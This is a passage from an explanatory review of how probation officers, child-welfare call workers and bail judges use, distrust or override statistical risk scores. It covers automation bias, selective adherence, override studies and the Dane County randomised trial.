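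Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Participants who have already given an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and a yes-or-no answer hides smaller changes in their estimates, such as from 80% to 60%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also told participants that the tool was right only 68% of the time. The Dutch software was closer to Green and Chen's arrangement, since officers completed OxRec just before they entered their final judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for keeping the person's and the tool's predictions separate, because combining independent predictions can be more accurate than showing the person the tool's prediction as advice.

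Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that people accept lenient advice more readily than harsh advice, but their figures leave room for doubt. They based this on 260 changes towards "will not reoffend" and only 130 towards "will reoffend". However, participants had initially predicted far more reoffending than the tool, so they disagreed with 1,149 of its lenient predictions and only 309 of its harsh ones. Seeing the tool's predictions reduced disagreement with the lenient ones by 18% and with the harsh ones by 26%. By this measure, participants were slightly more willing to accept harsh advice.

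### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a system's wrong output despite having evidence against it. For example, a defendant's score might include a conviction that an appeal court has quashed. The letter about the appeal is in his file, but the officer still copies "high risk" into the pre-sentence report. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the formula doesn't count threats, a defendant who has threatened a former partner might still get a low score. An officer who sees that score might not ask the police, who would have told her about the threats.

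In both examples, the officer could have found out that the score was misleading. Following a wrong score is automation bias only when the officer had some means of knowing better.

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), these studies suggest that time pressure and complicated tasks make the bias worse, and that people show less of it when they have to account for their decisions. Probation work involves all three. But while a pilot can check one instrument against another, a probation officer cannot check today whether someone will reoffend next year, only the facts behind the prediction.

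The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public decisions. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a later experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants supported this result. The finding is fairly reassuring about algorithms in particular, but people might still follow both kinds of advice too readily, and the comparison would not reveal that.

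A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public. The academy participants were less prone to automation bias and had a more realistic view of what AI can do. This supports the idea that training helps, but people who enter a military academy differ from the public in other ways too, and military decisions are quite different from those in sentencing reports. The experiment also suggests that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce unjustified distrust.

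### Distrust after seeing a tool fail

Psychologists call the opposite problem algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to rely on it less, even when it is still more accurate than they are, and they forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's.

Suppose an officer once supervised a man with a 10% risk score who went on to commit a robbery. Ever since, she has written in her pre-sentence reports that the tool "underestimates risk in cases of this kind" and given a higher risk level of her own. But if the tool is well calibrated, about one in ten people with that score will reoffend, so the robbery doesn't show that the score was wrong. She heard about the robbery because the man came back to court, but nobody told her about the people with the same score who didn't reoffend.

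Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to produce this kind of distrust. In a second experiment, they told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, and arranged the cases so that one group saw mostly wrong advice at first and another saw mostly right advice. They found no difference in how much the groups used the advice, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also knew from the start that the tool was wrong about a third of the time, so its mistakes can't have surprised them much. An officer whose training presents the score as reliable may react more strongly to its mistakes.

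People are also bad at judging how far to trust a tool. Participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment could not tell whether the tool had done well or badly on the 25 defendants they had seen. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the less accurate those predictions were. An officer's strong feeling that a tool is unreliable, or that she can predict more accurately than it does, is therefore weak evidence that she is right.

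Payment had more effect than experience, but only when it rewarded agreement with the tool. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that paying people for correct predictions did not make them change their answers more often after seeing the advice. Paying them to agree with the tool about doubled the share of changed answers, from 7.6% to between 14% and 16%. Asking officers for reasons only when they depart from guidance, as probation policy does, may have a similar effect.

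### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means trusting a score when it fits a stereotype of the person and discounting it when it doesn't. For example, an officer might write pre-sentence reports on two defendants who both score 45%, saying in one that the score "reflects an entrenched pattern of offending" and in the other that it "gives undue weight to old convictions". Either statement could be justified, so the bias only becomes visible when someone compares many of her reports and finds that she keeps using the first for defendants from one ethnic group.

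In 2019, Green and Chen found that a risk score's influence on people's predictions differed by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups, at 0.61 and 0.60. People who saw the score also estimated a higher risk than the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

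Where the score was higher than the unaided estimate, seeing it raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that was fairly small in practice and not statistically significant in the main analysis. Much of the bias was indirect. Race did not significantly predict who would get an estimate above the score, but previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates did. The formula had already counted these facts, so participants counted them twice, a mistake that an officer with no racial prejudice could also make. This mostly hurt Black defendants because they had longer records on average.

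The direction of racial bias also varies between such experiments. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), participants were less likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones when they could see race labels and photographs. The researchers thought the photographs might have made participants see the defendants more as people.

The most worrying result comes from real judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 American judges one written drug case each and asked them to choose between probation, jail and prison. The researchers varied only whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the file included risk assessment information. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the resulting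 probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

| | Relatively poor defendant | Relatively affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor defendant when they had no risk information and harsher towards him when they had it, although the information was the same for both men. The researchers think that poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and that a risk score draws the judge's attention to that likelihood. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the more general concern that better predictions need not lead to better decisions if a score makes officials care more about risk and less about their other aims.

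A probation officer who proposes a sentence has to strike the same balance, so this could well happen in a pre-sentence report. But the researchers chose a borderline case, in which judges had a lot of discretion and the defendant had a moderate to high risk of reoffending. They expect a weaker effect in a real courtroom, where judges have more evidence and meet the people involved.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with members of the public, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. More encouragingly, the pattern did not reappear among the 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that these officials had become more alert to discrimination, since their experiment took place shortly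 after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the public for other reasons, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. If the scandal does explain the difference, officials could become less alert as they forget it.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how trained staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most cases. It estimates the chance that a child will be placed in care outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the score for care outside the home reached 18, the tool labelled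 the case a "mandatory" investigation, although workers could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

For some time, the software wrongly read some of the data it needed as zero, including parts of families' child-welfare history. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done up to December 2017.

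The tool changed the workers' decisions. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they still used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the rest. Their judgement was often right. Social workers who visited the families opened a child-welfare case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

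Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of cases in which the mandatory label was wrong, only modestly below the 66% for all cases with that label. Some of the 57% probably deserved an investigation anyway, because the correct score may have been just below the threshold or the call may have been alarming. Still, wrong labels may have led to unnecessary investigations of a good many families.

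It is hard to say whether the workers noticed the errors, because a worker who hardly looked at the score and judged each call on its merits would have produced much the same pattern. The difference matters little for impartiality, since in both cases the worker relied on the evidence about the family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that workers followed the tool selectively by race. Among the highest-risk cases, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children.

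### Whether a probation officer could catch the same errors

The Allegheny workers heard the details of each call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they are less sure whether it helped that the tool showed only a number. If it had also listed the facts behind the score, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

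A probation officer has similar evidence from the prosecution papers and outside checks, and in some ways more, because she meets the person. If the software lost a defendant's six previous convictions and gave him a score of 8%, she would have a good chance of noticing the error.

Nothing in a defendant's file would have revealed the swapped formulas in the Dutch software. Officers with independent evidence can therefore protect people against missing or mistaken facts and very large errors, but they offer little protection against a wrong formula.

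Officers may also lack the time and experience that the hotline workers had. Most of the English and Welsh court reports that HM Inspectorate of Probation examined were short or oral, which leaves less time for checking. The Offender Assessment System has been in use since the early 2000s, so many officers have never assessed a defendant without a computed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether call workers who joined after the tool's introduction would do as well as those who joined before it, but could not tell from their data.

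Officials may also catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that were too high or too low because of human error. Judges tended to accept mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences but to discount mistakenly high ones. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, caught scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. This may be because hotline workers fear missing a child in danger, while an unusually long recommended sentence gives a judge reason to look again.

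### How far the experiments apply to trained officials

Most of these experiments used paid volunteers, so the results could look better or worse than they would with officials. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that volunteers don't represent experts and that they make predictions without having to make decisions. An officer who must defend her report in court has more reason to check a score than a volunteer who earns a few cents for an accurate prediction.

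On the other hand, volunteers have an easier task than officials, because they read a few relevant facts in the same order every time, while officials have to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and interviews. Expertise doesn't guarantee that officials use all this material well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a simple rule based on two factors best matched the choices of about three-quarters of the judges. An officer with a full caseload may well take similar short cuts, and relying on a risk score is an obvious one.

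Officials also face consequences that most experiments leave out. A released person who commits a serious offence can damage an official's career, but nobody can identify the prisoner who would not have reoffended if released. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues imitated this by charging participants more for missing a reoffender than for a false alarm. Those participants were 10.9 percentage points more likely to predict reoffending, even before they saw the tool's advice. The volunteers in most other experiments had no such reason to be cautious, so their predictions may be less harsh than an official's.

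The general findings are the most likely to carry over to officers. People shift their judgement part of the way towards a score, count some facts twice, and can't judge a tool's accuracy from a small number of cases. Probation training would not obviously prevent any of this. The exact figures are much less likely to carry over, because the score's influence in the two lay experiments ranged from large to slight depending on how the researchers presented it, and an agency's software may present it differently again.

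The studies of professionals disagree about bias against particular groups. Judges treated the poor defendant more harshly once they had risk information, but civil servants showed no selective adherence, and the hotline workers showed none by race. A manager can't tell whether a team of officers is biased without comparing their reports.

Judges defer blindly to risk scores less than critics often suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed, including those in real courts, where judges often override the tools. But probation officers may find it harder to doubt a score because they help to produce it, entering the answers themselves and often alone, whereas a judge receives the score from somebody else and hears both sides argue about what to do.

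## When officials override the score

Most agencies that use risk scores let officials override them. The official records a different band or recommendation, usually with a reason, and the original score stays on file, so researchers can compare both with what the person later did. In most studies so far, the tool's result was more accurate than the override, although a minority of officials did better than the tool.

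### How an override works

The US federal probation system has some of the clearest rules. Its officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a statistical tool with 15 items and a total score of 0 to 18. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 or more is high. The risk level guides how closely an officer supervises the person.

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, describes when officers may depart from the risk band. Officers may use a policy override for people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. For any other reason, they need a professional override, which the federal courts call "discretionary", and must write a full justification.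 A supervisor must approve either kind. The courts' guidance says overrides should be relatively rare.

An officer can apply a policy override knowing only that the person belongs to a listed group. Under rules in force until recently, a man convicted of a sex offence could go straight into the top band, whatever his age, work record or behaviour since. This replaces the formula's generalisation with a cruder one. An agency may have a good reason for such a rule, for example if nobody has tested its general tool on that group. But an officer who applies the rule is not making the judgement about the individual that a professional override is meant for.

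Pretrial officers usually override the tool's recommendation rather than the risk level. Riley (2024) explains in *Overriding (In)justice* that in Virginia, the risk level and the type of charge together determine whether the tool recommends release or detention. An officer who disagrees can enter a different recommendation, with a short paragraph of reasons for the court. Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. The judge can then depart from the tool's recommendation, the officer's or both.

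An officer can override a recommendation without disputing the score. Suppose she accepts that a man has a 45% risk of reconviction but cuts his reporting from weekly to monthly because he works on an oil rig. If she instead moves him down a band because a stroke has left him barely able to walk, she is claiming that the score is too high. Only the second override can be tested against reconviction figures, because in the first she accepted the score.

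### Testing whether overrides add information

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people as low risk, and officers move 100 of them to a higher band. Of the original 1,000, 100 reoffend. The more reoffenders there are among the people they moved, the more likely it is that the officers had information that the tool lacked.

| Reoffenders among the 100 moved up | Reoffending rate among the 900 left | What the result suggests |
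|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | The officers did no better than if they had drawn names at random |
| 30 | 7.8% | The officers knew something that the tool did not |
| 3 | 10.8% | The officers picked out people who were safer than average |

Small samples can mislead. If the 100 were chosen at random, between 4 and 16 of them would usually reoffend, so a result of 13 would prove little. An officer who overrides the score five times a year can learn almost nothing from her own results.

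Even if 30 of the 100 people reoffended, that would not justify every upward move. If the officers put all 100 in a band where half normally reoffend, they were right that these people were riskier than their scores suggested, but they overestimated the risk.

Closer supervision complicates the test because it can change whether people reoffend. An officer who sees a man every week may get him into drug treatment in time to prevent an offence. If 30 people would have reoffended but supervision reduces that number to 10, good overrides look worthless. Weekly visits and drug tests can also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, making poor overrides look accurate. To separate these effects, researchers need a good estimate of what the same people would have done without the override.

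### Overrides in federal probation

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people whose first PCRA assessment took place between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk band in 10.6% of cases. About 45% of these were policy overrides for sex offences, 7% were policy overrides on other grounds, and 48% were professional overrides.

Of the 27,480 overrides in the study, all but about 250 moved the person to a higher risk band. The tool had rated roughly 22,000 people as high risk, and officers moved only 33 of them to a lower band.

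Override rates varied widely by type of offence. In an earlier sample of 58,524 assessments, Cohen and colleagues found that officers had overridden the band for 77% of people convicted of sex offences, compared with 12% for firearms offences and 5% for drug offences. In the larger sample, 93% of the policy overrides for sex offences put the person in the top band. Of the people who reached the top band this way, 13.8% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the sample.

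The overrides also made the bands worse at predicting arrests. Among people with a sex-offence override, the AUC fell from 0.66 for the original bands to 0.51 for the adjusted ones, barely better than chance. This fall was almost inevitable, because a band that contains nearly everybody can't separate one person from another. The AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63, for professional overrides, where officers were supposed to use what they knew about the individual. Cohen and colleagues report that in the earlier sample, people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others in their original band, which matches the first row of the table above.

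The officers' written reasons suggest why the professional overrides added so little. The most common was substance abuse, cited in a quarter of cases, and others included criminal history and failure to comply with supervision. The PCRA already covers all of these. More than half of the reasons repeated something the tool had measured, so officers were counting the same facts twice. The arrest figures don't support giving these facts more weight than the formula does, though officers may have thought they deserved it. In some cases, officers raised someone's level because electronic monitoring or collecting a fine meant more work, which has nothing to do with risk.

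Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that closer supervision explains the low arrest rates of people whom officers had moved to higher risk bands. They point out that 15% of people with overrides had a new arrest, whether sorted by their original or adjusted bands. This argument doesn't work because both ways of sorting cover the same people and the same arrests, so the total would match even if supervision had prevented hundreds of offences. In the federal figures, the officers' bands fitted later arrests badly, but good supervision could explain some of the misfit.

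The federal courts have since changed the rule on sex offences, after research found that the PCRA predicts reoffending among people who have committed them, and that many of these people reoffend less than others on supervision. Officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign the supervision level. The figures above predate the change.

Studies of other tools have mostly found that overrides reduce accuracy, but not that they always raise the risk level. Cohen and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, in which officers lowered the risk level 144 times and raised it 93 times. Among the people with overrides, the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy was too small to be statistically significant.

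### Parole officers in Georgia

The state of Georgia uses a tool that scores each parolee from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper by an economist and an official of the state's supervision department, examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to one of these boundaries. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 15% and more lenient supervision for 11%, a far more even split than in the federal system.

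Within three years, 55% of the people with stricter supervision had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the tool. After the researchers allowed for differences in background, criminal record and supervision, the gap was between 5 and 8 percentage points. Lenient overrides made no significant difference to the arrest rate and are unlikely to have raised it by more than about four points. An agency could therefore use lenient overrides to save staff time with little or no harm to public safety.

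Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the officers recognised people who would benefit from closer supervision. Researchers studying the federal system also found relatively few new arrests among people whom officers had moved up, but they concluded that the officers had misjudged the risk, although a low arrest rate is consistent with both explanations.

The main analysis of the Georgia data compares parolees who had an override with parolees who did not, but officers chose whom to override, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Assamidanov and Powell reply that officers were stricter with people who had more violent convictions, so their arrest rate should have been higher, not lower. However, those people were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which may have lowered the rate. The statistical adjustments account for some of these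 differences, but not for anything officers noticed that nobody recorded. The researchers say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, so a comparison between parolees of strict officers and parolees of lenient ones would have been more convincing.

### Bail judges who beat the tool

Overrides are easier to test in bail decisions, at least where the law gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. A statistical tool scored both risks and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to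 detain.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers addressed this problem by using the near-random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges release almost everyone, so their cases show roughly how the whole range of defendants would behave. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release.

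The researchers made the comparison at each judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge would not look skilled just because she released few people. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again, the researchers compare them with the 80 defendants who have the lowest scores. If only 11 of the lowest-scoring 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate.

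By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure has a wide margin of error. The judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. That rate was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges jailed were on average less risky than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

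The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They did not differ from their colleagues in years of experience, sex, race or political affiliation, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the difference was not just luck. But the estimates are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges beat the tool.

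The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool lacked. When Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also read too much into an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant was accused of serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. That is a failure of impartiality as well as of prediction, because those defendants had nothing to do with the earlier case.

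These judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. A probation officer who has interviewed the defendant and called his employer may have better information, so the 90% figure doesn't apply directly to probation. The result also doesn't apply to sentencing, where a judge may depart from a score for reasons other than risk.

### Departures that nobody records

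The studies above cover departures that appear in an agency's records. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and found that officers also depart from scores in ways that leave little or no trace. She calls all of these departures overrides, using the word more broadly than most agencies do.

Some officers change the answers that go into the formula. When a defendant was near the line between release and detention, one Virginia officer would return to the questions on employment and drug history and, in his words, "play with it". He sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was legitimate. Officers' answers can also differ when no one is trying to change the result. One officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office required 30 and did not count odd jobs.

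Officers can also leave the recommendation unchanged but argue against it in the report. In Virginia, they can list "aggravating" circumstances for the judge without entering an override, and so stay under the 15% limit. In a district with no formal override procedure, supervisors added their own written accounts of the defendant to the papers that judges read.

Riley classifies these behaviours by four attributes:

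- Formality is how far rules or conventions govern the behaviour.
- Traceability is whether a record exists and whether it identifies the officer.
- Observability is who can see the behaviour, such as the judge or the public.
- Enforceability is whether the behaviour breaks an explicit rule.

An override in Virginia's case-management system is formal and traceable, and the court can see the reasons for it. None of these safeguards apply when an officer instead changes an answer about employment. The record may show only the final answer, the judge sees an ordinary score, and the rule on what counts as work may be too vague to establish that the officer broke it. The defendant's lawyer can challenge an override but will probably never learn about a changed answer.

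The classification deliberately leaves out the officer's motive and whether the change helps the defendant. Motives varied. One officer recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she thought they would die outside, although the tool doesn't measure danger to oneself. Another would not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences, "based just on the optics of the charge", even when they had no record. Some officers feared being blamed if a defendant committed a new crime. Concern for a defendant's life is at least a reason about that person, even if jail is a doubtful remedy, but a court can't learn anything about a defendant's risk from how the charge looks to the public.

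### The case for and against overrides

The main argument for overrides is that no formula covers everything that matters. A man who has had a stroke may be less able to reoffend, but the formula still counts his old convictions. Overrides also let officers correct for mistakes in the data, as hotline workers in Allegheny County often did in effect when their software gave families the wrong scores.

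Officers can also override a score out of mercy. An officer may reduce a woman's reporting requirements while she cares for a dying parent, without believing that her risk has fallen. Studies of accuracy undervalue such overrides. If the people who receive them reoffend at the rate their scores predicted, the studies count the overrides as failures, although the officers never made a prediction. But mercy can't explain much of the federal pattern, since almost every federal override made supervision stricter.

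Critics object that officers mostly use overrides to raise the risk level. A well-calibrated tool still overestimates the risk of some individuals and underestimates that of others, so officers who looked equally hard for both mistakes should find some of each. But only about 2% of the federal professional overrides lowered the risk level. Overrides also reduce consistency. Riley met one Virginia officer who thought nobody should ever override the tool, and another who did it so often that the state questioned him. These two officers could make different recommendations for defendants with the same record.

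Banning overrides would probably make things worse. Cohen and colleagues criticize overrides but still want to keep them, because officers who can't override might enter false answers or supervise people more closely than the risk band requires. Riley's interviews support this worry, since some officers were already adjusting answers in a state that allows overrides.

### Differences by race

In the earlier federal sample, officers overrode the band for 11.1% of white people and 6.4% of Black people. Most of this gap came from policy overrides, especially those for sex offences, which were disproportionately applied to white people. The rates for professional overrides were almost the same, at 3.1% and 2.8%. Nearly all the overrides moved people to a higher band, so these figures are not evidence that federal officers used them mainly against Black people.

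In Georgia, by contrast, white parolees made up 43% of the cases in which officers followed the tool but only 35% of those in which they chose stricter supervision. The data included only Black and white parolees. These percentages are unadjusted, and the people with stricter supervision also had more violent convictions, so the comparison can't separate selective adherence from differences between the cases.

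Angelova and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between white and non-white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. About a third of the judges produced a smaller racial gap in release than the tool would have. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and racial fairness did not conflict, at least in this city.

Other research is mixed. In studies that Riley reviews, including one of judges in Kentucky, overrides more often favoured white defendants, whereas in child-welfare work human discretion may have reduced racial disparities. The effect of discretion on these disparities appears to depend on who exercises it and over which decisions.

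### What an override rate can show

Agencies often judge their officers by how often they override the score. Cohen and colleagues quote advice from developers of risk tools that the rate should be at most 10%, and perhaps at most 2 or 3%. Little evidence supports such limits. Among the bail judges, the override rate was not significantly related to skill. A cap can also do harm. If an officer who has used up her 15% by November refuses to consider a deserving case in December, English courts would call that fettering her discretion.

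A high override rate may mean that officers are prejudiced or fearful, that the tool is poor, or that a policy requires overrides for a large group. The 77% rate for sex offences in federal probation mostly reflected a policy, so a manager would have been wrong to blame individual officers for it.

A low override rate is no more reassuring. It may mean that officers examined each case and agreed with the tool, or that they never looked beyond the score. Officers may also be changing answers in the assessment instead of overriding the score, or not using the scores at all. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, cites research in which probation officers completed the risk assessments as required but rarely used the scores to decide how to supervise people. Officials may also follow a recommendation they disagree with because departing from it could have consequences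 for them. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation in itself made bail judges more lenient in borderline cases, and thinks it may have done so by changing the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

A manager can learn more about a team's impartiality from the direction of its overrides and the reasons for them than from the override rate. If an office raises the risk level of 200 people in a year and lowers nobody's, and most of the reasons repeat factors already included in the score, it has a problem even if its override rate is only 5%. Officers who defer to the score without thinking leave no overrides to review, so the manager should also read some of the files in which officers followed it.

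## What happened to defendants when courts were given scores

Judges often override risk scores, so adopting a tool does not necessarily change how a court treats defendants. The best evidence on the effects of statistical tools comes from Wisconsin, Virginia and Kentucky. Judges in each state changed some decisions after they received scores or recommendations. But neither time in jail nor new offences clearly fell in Wisconsin or Virginia, and in Kentucky the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly.

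### The randomised trial in Dane County

In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin decided to introduce the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings, and let Harvard Law School researchers test it in a randomised trial. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe this was the first such trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

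At these hearings, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether a newly arrested person may leave jail on a signature bond, a promise to come back to court, or must first deposit cash bail. Clerks calculated the scores for every case, but gave the commissioner a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not see which number would come next, so they could not steer a case into either group. With or without the printout, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

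The early analyses cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year. The percentages below follow from the counts published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Scores withheld (943 people) | Scores provided (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
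| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners agreed with the tool's recommendation in 70% of the cases where they never saw it, presumably because they were looking at much the same criminal records. Agreement was 5.6 points higher when they did see it, and only that increase reflects the tool's influence.

Commissioners who saw the scores were harsher when the tool advised cash bail and more lenient when it didn't, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. Defendants' later behaviour was also similar whether or not the commissioner had the scores. In Imai and colleagues' data, 27.3% of defendants whose commissioner had the scores engaged in new criminal activity and 29.7% missed a court date, compared with 28.0% and 29.3% of the others.

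In the early data, the scores also seemed to make commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. By a simple count, 16% of women got cash bail when the commissioner had the scores, compared with 21% without them. With only about 200 women in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the full trial, which ran until the end of 2019. They show a clearer effect on decisions but, again, little change in outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the scores, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Across the whole trial, the rate of new criminal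 activity was 28% with the scores and 27% without, and there was no significant change in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses. One is that the tool did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct, though it might still have spared people needless bail.

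The same commissioners handled both groups in the trial, so they may have learned from the printouts which facts to look for and then looked for them in cases without printouts too. Randomisation can't fix this problem, which would make the tool's effect seem smaller than it was.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the researchers delivered their final report.

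### Commissioner, tool, or both together

A tool can change decisions without making them more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as too harsh if the commissioner sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe how that person would have behaved, but randomisation still allows a comparison.

In the group with scores, 53.1% of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% in the group without scores. Cash bail was unnecessary for anyone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. If the share of such people was the same in both groups, unnecessary cash bail was 0.7 percentage points less common with scores, whatever that share was. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in decisions that were too lenient. The commissioner was about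 as accurate with the scores as without them.

No court let the tool decide by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for the tool alone. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner alone, especially on non-white defendants. For violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall. The researchers then varied how bad they considered an unnecessary cash bail relative to a mistaken signature bond, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The tool alone was not clearly better at any point in that range.

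Part of the reason is that the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. A rule that recommends bail that much more often will usually recommend it unnecessarily more often too, however well it ranks people. The county adopted the table that turns scores into recommendations, and it could have set milder thresholds. This helps explain why the results favoured the tool in the previous section's study of 62 bail judges, where the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed and so tested only the ranking.

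Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs for each person to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It too was harsher than the commissioners and made more errors. The researchers used one prompt and an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision.

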